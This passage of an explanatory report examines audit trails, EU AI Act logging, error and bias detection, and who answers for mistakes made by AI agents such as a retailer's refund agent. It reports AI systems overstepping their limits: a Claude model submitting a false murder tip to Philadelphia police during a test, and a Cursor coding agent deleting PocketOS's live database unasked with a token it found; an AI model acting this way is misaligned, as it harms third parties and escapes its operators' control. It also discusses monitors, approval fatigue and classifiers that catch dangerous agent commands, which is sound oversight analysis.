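Ojewale and colleagues offer a partial solution for companies that don't want to share everything. The vendor could keep its instructions secret but give the retailer a signed reference to them, together with their hash. If a dispute arose, the vendor would have to produce a text with that hash, so it could not quietly substitute a better version. They also suggest that a neutral organisation could run a shared ledger for supply chains with many companies.

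The retailer can't use a signed reference to force the vendor to produce the text, and the reference is useless if the vendor has deleted the original or gone out of business. The retailer would be safer with its own copy of everything that affects a customer's case, including the retrieved passages and each tool's results. These passages and results are mostly the retailer's own policies and orders, so the vendor has little reason to keep them secret. The retailer should ask for this copy before signing the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

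### Logging duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some logging compulsory for systems that it classes as high-risk, which include many of those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Three of its articles divide the work:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and major changes, and to monitor the system in use.
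- Article 19 requires the provider, which is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to keep those logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- Article 26 requires the deployer to keep them for at least six months too.

Other EU or national laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

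These duties are narrower than the trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose. Article 12 states the purposes of the logs but lists their minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It does not require a hash chain or a record of waivers. Six months is also a short retention period for some disputes. A job applicant who learns after eight months that other candidates suspect the same screening tool may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the logs.

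Articles 19 and 26 also apply only to logs the company controls. This limit is reasonable, since a company cannot keep logs it does not have, but it leaves the problem that Piernot and Jankov describe. A deployer whose supplier holds all the useful logs can fully meet its retention duty and still be unable to explain a decision.

None of these duties is in force yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws. The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards for compliance were late. One of these, ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, was still a draft at the time. Companies that build their audit trails before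 the standards are final may have to change the format later, but they will already have records.

These rules would probably not cover the refund agent even if the retailer sold in the EU, because deciding ordinary refunds is not on the list of high-risk uses. The retailer would be keeping an audit trail for its own purposes, so it has to decide how much is worth recording.

### Storage, privacy and staff

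Storage is unlikely to be the main cost for a business of this size. If each request produced 100 kilobytes of text, or roughly 30 pages, 10,000 requests a month would fill about one gigabyte. Six years of records would come to 72 gigabytes, which a cloud provider might store for less than £2 a month. Larger systems can generate millions of entries, and Ojewale and colleagues warn that organisations will need software to summarise and search them. Even for the retailer, paying people to maintain and read the trail would cost far more than storing it.

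Privacy is a harder problem, because customers include personal details in refund requests, such as an illness or a separation that explains a change of address. A complete trail would collect these details in one place, where an employee could misuse them or a hacker could steal them. Ojewale and colleagues advise organisations to prefer metadata, such as times and version numbers, to the full text. Their own software stores hashes of requests and replies, with an optional short preview.

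This protects customers but makes some errors impossible to reconstruct. A hash can confirm that a copy of a message is genuine, but nobody can recover the message from it. If the retailer had stored only hashes of the policy passages, it could tell that the two customers' searches had returned different text, but not what the text was. Since its policy is not private, the retailer can store the policy passages, tool results and decisions in full for years, and keep customers' own words for a shorter time under tighter access.

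Removing an entry from an append-only store breaks the chain, so to be able to delete personal data, the retailer can keep the messages in a separate database and put only their hashes in the chain. When it deletes a message, the hash remains and the chain still passes its checks. The retailer should add a long random value to each message before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short message, hash the guess and look for a match. Once the retailer deletes the random value along with the message, nobody can check a guess against the remaining hash.

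If the retailer sends proposed refusals to staff, the trail will also show how long each person spent on each case. Managers need some of this information, since approvals within three seconds suggest that nobody is reading the claims. But they could also use it to rank employees by speed and discipline the slowest, who may be the most careful. Staff might respond by approving claims faster, or by opening a claim and waiting half a minute before accepting it unread. Either would make the trail a worse guide to the quality of review.

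Ojewale and colleagues say that logs should not become an excuse for surveillance, and that every access to them should be recorded. The retailer could go further by showing managers review times only for the whole team, and by allowing access to one person's cases only when investigating a particular error. Managers could still tell from the team figures if reviews had become a formality, but they could not identify an individual who approves everything unread. The retailer would have to accept that gap or use planted test cases to find such a person.

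## Detecting errors and bias after release

An audit trail shows what the agent did in a particular case, but someone first has to suspect that the decision was wrong. The refused customer may never complain, so the retailer has to look for wrong decisions that nobody has reported. It also has to check whether these errors affect some customers more than others, which is difficult when the agent's decisions vary by chance.

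### What monitoring needs

Unpredictable behaviour makes it harder to meet all four requirements for monitoring an AI system: a definition of error, a way to learn the right answer, enough cases to reveal a pattern, and a system that stays the same while the cases accumulate.

Refusing a return the policy allows is clearly an error. A goodwill refund is harder to classify, because the policy lets the agent decide whether to pay. If the agent pays one customer and refuses another with the same story, neither decision breaks a rule, so a reviewer who reads one case at a time will accept both. An agent with an open-ended goal can also do things nobody thought to define as errors, such as splitting one refund into three payments.

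In interviews by Lyu and colleagues, 18 of 20 developers of software-engineering agents said they lacked a trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good. Some relied on existing tests just because they were available, although these could be out of date or reject a better solution. One regulated organisation paired each agent with a second agent that tracked the first agent's results in use, such as whether staff adopted its work and whether it prevented defects.

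The number of cases a reviewer needs depends on how the agent fails. If the patchy agent made ten errors, all of them would involve gift cards, and the reviewer would soon see the cause. Ten errors by the erratic agent would have nothing in common, so she would need many more cases just to tell whether the error rate had changed. The vendor might replace the model before she had them.

### Ways of finding errors

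The simplest method is for a person to review a random sample. Reviewing 2% of the retailer's 10,000 monthly requests, at two minutes each and £15 an hour, would cost about £100 a month. If the agent wrongly refuses one request in 200, the sample of 200 will contain one wrongful refusal on average, and in 37% of months it will contain none. A sample of 200 refusals would catch more of these errors. If 50 of the month's 2,000 refusals are wrong, the sample would contain five of them on average and almost always at least one. The retailer still needs to sample some approvals to catch wrongful payments.

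Automated checks can cover every case if a programmer can write the rule in code. Khatchadourian and Franco checked whether totals from database queries came within 5% of known values, and whether client messages contained the required disclaimer word for word. The retailer's software could similarly flag every refusal where the order was still within the returns period. It could not check whether a coat was unworn, and the retailer would not need the agent if a rule could settle every case.

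A second language model can judge cases that need some interpretation, but it also makes mistakes. The table shows a judge that catches 90% of wrongful refusals and wrongly flags 5% of correct refusals.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Correct refusals | 98 | 1,852 | 1,950 |
| All refusals | 143 | 1,857 | 2,000 |

Only 31% of the flagged refusals are wrongful. A manager who took the judge's count at face value would put the share of wrongful refusals at 7.2%, when it is 2.5%. If the retailer knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the figure:

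true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

This gives (7.15 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or about 2.5%. The estimate is sensitive to the judge's error rates. If the retailer assumed that the judge wrongly flagged 6% of correct refusals instead of 5%, the estimate would fall to 1.4%. To measure these rates, people have to review a sample of the judge's decisions and repeat the review whenever the judge's model changes. A judge built on the same model as the agent may also misread the same messages that the agent does. The teams that Lyu and colleagues describe preferred checks that software could run and used model judges only when necessary.

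Complaints are easy to collect and can reveal errors that no one thought to test for, but they come only from people who know or suspect that something went wrong and are willing to say so. They can therefore conceal bias when some groups are less likely to complain. If 20 native speakers receive wrongful refusals and 20% complain, the retailer gets four complaints. If 30 people who write in a second language receive wrongful refusals and 10% complain, it gets three. The group with more wrongful refusals would then appear to have fewer problems.

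In a drift test, software regularly sends the agent the same set of requests and compares the results with earlier ones. This works well for a patchy agent that passes the same 95 of 100 requests every night, because one new failure indicates a change. An erratic agent with the same average will usually pass between 91 and 99, so a real fall from 95 to 92 could easily go unnoticed for days unless the retailer runs each request several times. One developer interviewed by Lyu and colleagues ran the same model and software twice, got different scores, and concluded, "The regression test itself is broken." A fixed set of requests also cannot show that customers have started asking about something new, so the retailer should track the mix of incoming requests as well.

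### Faults that looked like normal variation

Developers with far more data than the retailer can miss errors for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that ran its Claude models. Users began reporting worse answers in early August. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing these reports from the usual variation in feedback, and began investigating only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

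The first fault began on August 5 and initially sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

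In its first weeks, the fault would have been hard to detect with a standard test. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a benchmark score of 90% would have dropped only to about 89.3%. Telling those scores apart reliably would take roughly 28,000 tasks before the fault and as many after it. Some users experienced a much larger change, because a conversation that reached the wrong server usually stayed there. Their complaints conflicted with the experience of other users, who noticed nothing wrong.

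The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes removed the most probable next word from the list of candidates, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. A temporary repair from December 2024 had hidden this third fault until engineers removed the repair, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The fault's behaviour also depended on which operations had run before and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

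Anthropic says that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to connect user reports with particular changes. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which protected users but made the faults harder to reproduce. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and planning to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

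A retailer whose agent ran on one of these models would probably have seen a few odd replies among thousands of normal ones. It could not have identified the cause, but if it had recorded the time and model version of each reply, it could have noticed that the odd ones began in August and reported this to its vendor.

### A false police tip

An error can also go unnoticed when the action succeeds. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a public website in Philadelphia. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was carrying out a test in which it made up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and performed them.

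The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the fake tip on September 28, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. Most of the delay was therefore in detection. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The police had not noticed the tip either until Anthropic told them about it. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam filter limited the harm, but it also prevented detectives from reading the tip and questioning where it came from. The retailer could have a similar problem if its email system sent complaints about the agent to a junk folder.

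Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the cases found as having minimal real-world impact. The company suspended live internet access in internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Records help detect errors only if someone searches all the relevant ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts in an earlier investigation left out a set that contained a further incident.

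### Telling bias from chance

A system is biased when it consistently treats groups of people differently across many comparable cases. Arbitrary variation also gives comparable cases different results, but the differences are unrelated to group membership. A single pair of decisions is not enough to distinguish bias from arbitrary variation.

Testers often look for bias with matched pairs that differ only in a detail such as the customer's name. Take a borderline request for a goodwill refund that the agent approves 70% of the time, whether the name on it is Emily Clark or Aisha Khan. The two customers get different answers if the agent approves one and refuses the other:

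0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

The agent therefore treats the pair differently 42% of the time, even without any bias. In half of those cases, or 21% of all runs, Emily gets the money and Aisha does not. A tester who ran the pair only once might report discrimination after seeing this result, or fairness after seeing matching answers, without good evidence for either conclusion.

Now compare this with an agent that approves Emily's request 80% of the time and Aisha's only 60% of the time.

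| | Unbiased agent (70% and 70%) | Biased agent (80% and 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers | 42% | 44% |
| Only Emily approved | 21% | 32% |
| Only Aisha approved | 21% | 12% |

A gap of 20 percentage points barely changes how often the answers differ. Bellibatlu and M. (2026), in *Instability Floors*, explain why. They call the share of differing pairs the flip rate, and compare it with a floor, which is how often the agent contradicts itself when the tester changes nothing. If the agent approves one name with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, then

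flip rate = floor + (*p* − *q*)²

For the biased agent, two runs with Emily's name disagree 32% of the time and two runs with Aisha's disagree 48% of the time, so the floor is the average, 40%. The gap of 0.2 between the two names raises the flip rate by only its square, 0.04, to 44%. A flip rate close to the floor is therefore poor evidence of fairness.

The direction of the differences is much more informative. In 100 runs of the pair, the biased agent would on average favour Emily 32 times and Aisha 12 times. An unbiased agent would produce a split at least that uneven among 44 differing pairs less than 1% of the time. Bellibatlu and M. therefore recommend a signed paired test, which counts how often each group comes out ahead. The tester needs repeated runs and a variety of requests and names, because one pair might reveal only a quirk in how the model responds to the name Emily.

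### Audits that measure the noise first

Several audits from 2026 apply this reasoning to language models. Bellibatlu and M. ran a medical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patient descriptions. Its action differed in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for decisions to escalate a patient to intensive care, but 17.9% for whether to be cautious about controlled substances, where the researchers had given the agent no practical criteria. Sixteen descriptions are too few for a precise estimate, but the contrast suggests that the retailer could make its agent more consistent by specifying when a goodwill refund is appropriate.

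The noise floor also depends on the model. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites related work that found floors from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models from five vendors. A flip rate of 15% could therefore be a warning sign in one model but below the usual noise in another. The pain study used two names per group and gave both members of each pair the same random seed, which removes some of the chance differences between them. It also reported the smallest difference it could reliably have detected, so that readers would not mistake a small study's failure to find bias for evidence that there was none.

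Some models are too unstable to audit in this way. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) first repeated each emergency case unchanged. The medical model MedGemma-4B-PT gave the same urgency rating every time in only 3.72% of cases, and its ratings differed by an average of 1.52 levels between two runs. The researchers left it out of the bias tests because they could not have separated bias from noise. That was sensible for their study, but a hospital should not be reassured by the missing result.

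The design of an audit can also produce apparent bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. They planned 36 comparisons in advance. With that many tests at the 5% level, one or two would probably look significant by chance even if no model were biased, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. None of the 36 differences remained significant.

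Researchers planted artificial differences of known size in the data to check that their method could find bias, and the measured differences tracked them. But the models nearly always recognised an obvious audit, which weakens the result. The models also favoured whichever applicant came first in a list, and this effect was as large as any demographic effect the researchers measured. If an audit always listed Emily before Aisha, testers could mistake the order effect for racial bias. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) guards against this by running questions twice with the answer options swapped, which doubles the cost. The models it tests also report a probability for each possible answer, so a tester can read off a 70% tendency directly. An agent that takes many steps has no single number like this, so the tester has to run it repeatedly.

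Other audits do find bias. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) asked 11 models to assign priorities to emergency calls in two languages, producing 19,800 classifications. Of the 15 pairs of scenarios, six described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation. In these, changing the person's religious appearance, gender or race made almost no difference. All the notable bias appeared in the other nine, where there was no clear sign of a threat. The researchers set the temperature to zero and attribute the variation within each scenario to changes in wording. Server load could also have contributed, but averaging over 30 runs makes it an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern.

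These results suggest that the retailer should concentrate its bias tests on borderline requests. If a coat is plainly unworn and within the returns period, the customer's name can have little effect on the decision. Bias and chance can both have more effect when the customer gives a vague account of a lost receipt.

### Whether arbitrary treatment is unfair

Fairness researchers were studying arbitrary decisions before language models became common. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) examined simpler models that sort people into two classes, such as those who should and should not get a loan. It measured self-consistency, or how often models trained on different samples of data agree about the same person. If 70% of such models would approve an applicant, two of them agree 58% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected from coin flips.

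*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, concludes that predictions about some people vary so much between models that the decisions are effectively arbitrary. A lender normally uses only one of these models, so an applicant would get the same answer every time she applied, but that answer is arbitrary because slightly different training examples could have reversed it.

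A customer with a valid claim to a refund is entitled to her money, so refusing her is wrong even if the agent is equally likely to refuse customers from every group. A lottery is a reasonable way to share out something scarce, such as school places, among people with equal claims, but refunds are not scarce.

The case is less clear for goodwill refunds, to which nobody is entitled. A 70% chance for every customer treats them equally in one sense, and two human employees might also have decided differently. Still, any reason the retailer gave the refused customer would apply equally to the one who was paid. The chances may also become unequal if customers can ask again, because a second independent attempt raises the chance of approval from 70% to 91%. Customers who know this, or have the time and confidence to try it, will do better. If they belong disproportionately to one group, the arbitrary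 variation becomes a systematic difference between groups.

Removing the randomness would not necessarily help. A deterministic agent might refuse the same customer however often she asked, and if many shops used the same product, they could all refuse her. Random variation at least spreads refusals across different customers. The strongest reason to regard discrimination as worse than arbitrary treatment is probably that it repeatedly disadvantages the same people.

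As an alternative, the thesis describes combining many models and making no prediction when the result would be arbitrary. A retailer could adapt this by running its agent five times on each request, with the payment tool disconnected, and passing the case to an employee unless all five decisions agree. A request with a 70% chance of approval on each run would reach an employee 83% of the time. Like majority voting, this would multiply the running cost and would not help with a patchy agent.

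### How many cases a comparison needs

Matched pairs test invented requests, but the retailer also needs to know how the agent treats its actual customers. Suppose it wants to find out whether wrongful refusals affect 4% of requests from one group and 6% from another. Statisticians commonly plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists, and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. The number of reviewed cases needed in each group is approximately

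*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 4% and 6%, the result is 7.84 × 0.0948 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,900 cases per group.

Reviewing 2% of requests gives the retailer 200 cases a month, or 100 per group if split equally. The review would take about 19 months, and by then the model would probably have changed, so the early and late cases would come from different systems. After one month, the review could reliably detect only a very large gap between the groups, such as 4% in one and more than 15% in the other.

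Published audits have the same uncertainty when groups are small. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of the reproducibility of fairness audits, reports one result on diabetes data with a gap of 4.6 percentage points between racial groups. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 10.1 points, so the true gap could be minor or very serious.

Detecting a difference between groups takes far more cases when errors are rarer. If the rates were 0.4% and 0.6%, closer to the one in 200 assumed for the refund agent, the retailer would need about 19,500 cases per group. At 100 a month, collecting them would take more than 16 years.

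The retailer can speed up the comparison by spending £1,000 a month to review every refusal instead of a random 2% of requests. The reviews would then cover the wrongful refusals among all 10,000 requests, or 5,000 per group if the groups are equal in size. The comparison would take about four months, assuming reviewers recognise every wrongful refusal.

It also assumes the retailer knows which group each customer belongs to. Shops rarely record ethnicity or first language, and guessing either from a name would introduce errors that tend to hide real differences. Asking customers would create a new record of sensitive data, and those who answered might not be typical.

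Matched pairs avoid this problem because the testers choose the names themselves. The testers also don't need to know the right decision, since two requests that differ only in the name should have the same chance of approval. The retailer could run 2,000 pairs in a day and repeat them after each update. But changing a name does not test how the agent responds to people writing in a second language. To test that, the retailer could take real messages from such customers, have fluent writers restate the same facts, and run both versions many times. If the agent approved the fluent versions more often, the retailer would have evidence of bias even if no customer had complained.

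## Who answers for an error inside and between organisations

Once the retailer has found a wrongful refusal, its managers will want to know who is responsible. That could mean who caused it, who is to blame, who has to explain it or who has to put it right, and each may be a different party.

### Cause, blame, explanation and repair

A party helps cause an error if the error would not have happened without something it did. It is to blame if what it did was also wrong, such as ignoring a known risk. It is accountable if it must explain the outcome to someone who can impose consequences. It has a duty of repair if it must put things right, for example by paying a refund or fixing the system.

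In the case of the coat, the vendor helped to cause the refusal because its search tool left out the holiday extension. The customer also helped to cause it, by calling the item an unworn coat rather than a Christmas present, but nobody would blame her. If a manager at the retailer skipped the test of the holiday extension to save time, he may be more to blame than the vendor. The head of customer service has to explain the refusal because she owns the agent, even if she knows nothing about search tools. The retailer owes the customer a refund whoever was at fault.

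### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that when learning machines cause harm, there is sometimes nobody we can justly hold responsible. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if she had control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody controls or can foresee what a learning system does in a particular case.
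3. Nobody is therefore to blame for what it does.

Matthias supports the first premise with everyday examples. A manufacturer's instructions describe how a product will behave, which gives the user control over it. If someone uses a candle as intended and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, the technician is not to blame and society bears the loss.

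To support the second premise, Matthias imagines a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the system had changed its own parameters since installation. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

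The refund agent differs slightly from the lift because its model's parameters stay fixed until someone replaces the model. But nobody can foresee a particular reply from the agent either, because sampling is random and the model is sensitive to wording, so the second premise could apply to it too.

### Deployment as a choice

The usual reply is that people can foresee the kind of error even when they cannot foresee the individual case. Someone who throws bricks off a roof with his eyes shut is to blame if he hits a person, even though he could not foresee whom he would hit. Nobody at the retailer could have known that the agent would refuse this customer on January 15, but the managers could have known that it would refuse some valid claims, since even 300 clean tests could not rule out 100 wrong decisions a month. They also controlled whether to launch the agent and whether an employee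 would read its refusals.

Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He calls this a different point and adds that a safe alternative may not have existed. It is a different point, but it often identifies who should have acted differently, which is what the injured person wants to know. The retailer did have a safe alternative, because its employees could have continued to decide refusals.

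The reply does not close the gap completely. Suppose the retailer tested the agent carefully, limited its permissions and set up an appeals desk, and the agent still wrongly refused someone a refund. Perhaps nobody is to blame, as with the Mars vehicle. However, the argument concerns only blame, and a company can assign the duties to explain and repair before it knows which errors will occur. That is enough for the customer, because the retailer can still pay the refund. It is less satisfactory for a patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis, another of Matthias's examples, because money and an explanation may not make up for the harm.

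Assigning these duties in advance also makes errors easier to foresee. A manager who knows she will have to explain the agent's mistakes has a reason to pay for tests and records.

### Many hands and the nearest human

When many people each contribute a little to a bad outcome, it can seem that none of them did enough to answer for it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. A vendor's engineer might have cut the number of search results from five to three to make replies faster. Someone at the retailer added a page about gift cards, which pushed the holiday extension into fourth place, and a manager skipped a test.

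Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, call this distributed causation and say that when an AI agent goes wrong, the failure is "everyone's and no one's". This seems too pessimistic for the refund agent. Nobody controlled the whole chain, but the engineer, the policy writer and the manager each controlled one part and can answer for it, provided somebody recorded who did what.

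Organisations may instead blame whoever was closest to the error. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. But a moral crumple zone protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator. *Moral crumple zones*, a short account of her work, mentions the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France flight and the safety driver in an Uber test car. They had limited control over the automated systems but took much of the blame.

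The Air France case shows how an explanation of an accident can focus on the operators. SiliconANGLE's *Why agentic AI governance is falling short* (2026) attributes the 2009 crash of flight 447 to automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much. It says the crew had become so comfortable with automation that they misunderstood a sensor fault. Even if this explanation is accurate, it leaves out the people who designed the aircraft's alarms and decided how it would return control to the pilots.

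Elish's idea does not excuse every operator. A fair test is whether the person had the information, time and authority to act differently. The Post Office blamed British sub-postmasters for Horizon's false shortfalls, but the sub-postmasters could rarely get the data they needed to challenge those figures. At the retailer, the employee who reviews proposed refusals is the most likely to take the blame. Her name is on the approval, even if her manager gave her 20 seconds per case and the screen did not show the holiday extension. Customers may blame her too, just as people in the ultrasound study lowered their ratings of the technician for his visible mistakes.

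### A table of roles for the refund agent

The retailer can reduce both problems by deciding before launch who answers for what. The table also lists what each party needs to do its job.

| Role | Holder | Answers for | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Head of customer service | The decision to use the agent, its permissions, and explanations to customers | Power to delay a release, and a budget for testing |
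| Validator | A risk analyst who did not set up the agent | The quality of the tests and an honest report of the results | Direct access to the directors, and time to test each update |
| Stop authority | The duty manager on each shift | Pausing the agent when its payments or refusals look wrong | A switch that works without the vendor, and no penalty for a false alarm |
| Reviewer | Customer-service employees | Their own decisions on the cases they receive | The order, dates and policy on one screen, and enough time |
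| Incident lead | Operations manager | Saving the records, finding other affected customers and arranging their refunds | The audit trail, and a named contact at the vendor |
| Vendor | A named product manager | Its instructions, search tool and choice of model version | Notice from the developer before the model changes |
| Developer | A named support contact | Accurate information about the model's limits and versions | Reports of failures from vendors |

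Anyone who has a duty without the means to carry it out may become a crumple zone. For example, a duty manager who must telephone the vendor to stop the agent bears the blame for delays they cannot prevent.

According to Hsu and colleagues, organisations also need to settle who takes over when an agent cannot continue. At T3, the refund agent's tier, a person takes over, and the researchers say the risk lies in this handoff. If the refund agent runs all night but its reviewers go home at six, the retailer has to decide whether unclear cases wait until morning.

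Contracts have to cover the roles outside the company. The retailer could require the vendor to give 30 days' notice of a new model, supply the records of disputed cases and respond to serious incidents within four hours. The contract should also state who pays if the vendor's search tool causes wrongful refusals. The retailer usually has no contract with the developer, so the vendor needs matching terms in its own contract with the developer. A vendor that gets only two weeks' notice of a model's retirement cannot safely promise the retailer 30 days. In exchange, the retailer should tell the vendor before changing its returns policy.

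With these arrangements, the incident lead could use the record to find the missing extension after the customer's complaint, then search for other refusals of orders delivered 31 to 60 days earlier. The retailer could pay all those customers, and the vendor could repair the search tool, before anyone settled who was to blame.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database on April 24, 2026 to a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a statement by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it encountered a login credential that did not match.

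The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. The volume held the live customer database. The agent found an access token, which works like a password, in an unrelated file and sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give instructions. The deletion took nine seconds, and no person had to confirm it.

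The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and emails. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the data was back by Sunday. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane.

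Railway published its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two companies agree on most of the events but disagree about the token.

| Party | Contribution | What the parties say |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Sent a deletion command that nobody had requested, without checking what the volume held | Crane and Railway agree |
| Cursor, the tool maker | Did not block the command | Crane says Cursor's documentation promised guardrails against destructive actions; Leib reports no response from Cursor |
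| Railway, the cloud provider | Deleted the volume immediately, although its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action | Railway agrees and has added the delay to its API |
| PocketOS, the company | Kept a token with full access in a file the agent could read, and had no recent backup elsewhere | Crane says Railway offered no narrower tokens and gave no warning; Railway says narrower ones existed but its set-up process did not make the choice obvious |

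Several of these contributions were decisive, unlike the small ones in the refund case. The database would have survived if Railway had delayed the deletion, or if the token had covered only website addresses, which was all PocketOS needed it for. Cursor might also have prevented the loss by blocking the command. Each company is still responsible for its own part, even though another could have stopped the deletion.

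Crane mainly blamed Cursor and Railway. Cooper described the agent as a "rogue customer AI" with a token that gave it full permission, which puts the problem on the customer's side. Railway's missing delay seems the most serious failing, because its dashboard already had this safeguard and the gap could have affected many customers. PocketOS was also careless to leave a powerful token where an agent could find it, but Crane says he did not know how powerful it was. This reduces his share of the blame, but not his company's duty to help its customers.

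When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken, which he called a confession. The command Railway received is better evidence of what happened. The confession also did not remedy the harm, because the agent could not compensate the rental companies.

The case also shows a limit of the role table. Nobody with stop authority could have reacted in nine seconds, so only restrictions already in place could have saved the database. An agreed incident contact might have helped afterwards. Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Crane still did not know whether Railway could recover the data.

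### When approval is a real check

Crane wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a person typing the volume's name. This would have given someone a chance to stop the deletion. But a person who sees dozens of such requests a day may approve them without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

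Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming tool approve 97% of permission requests. This alone does not show that they are careless, because most requests are probably safe. If the refund agent proposes 2,000 refusals a month and 50 are wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 97.5% of them and a reviewer who read nothing would approve 100%, so the approval rate barely distinguishes the two.

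The share of bad requests that people catch is more informative. According to the website Hyrax, Anthropic tested this with 1,053 dangerous commands. People blocked 143 of them (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) and missed 116. People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic sells the tool and has an interest in showing that it needs less supervision, although the gap is very large.

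If the retailer's reviewers also caught only 13.6% of errors, they would find about seven of the 50 wrongful refusals each month. Checking every refusal costs £1,000, so each error caught would cost almost £150 instead of £20. The reviewers might do much better, because refund cases are easier to understand than programming commands. The retailer would need planted test cases to find out.

People may pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections were probably about preference rather than danger. Still, they count against SiliconANGLE's claim that people will ignore or turn off warnings from an AI system's safeguards.

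Pressure to produce more can weaken review across a whole company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. By April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

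The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and human reviewers left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, but reviewers evidently did not have twice as much attention to give.

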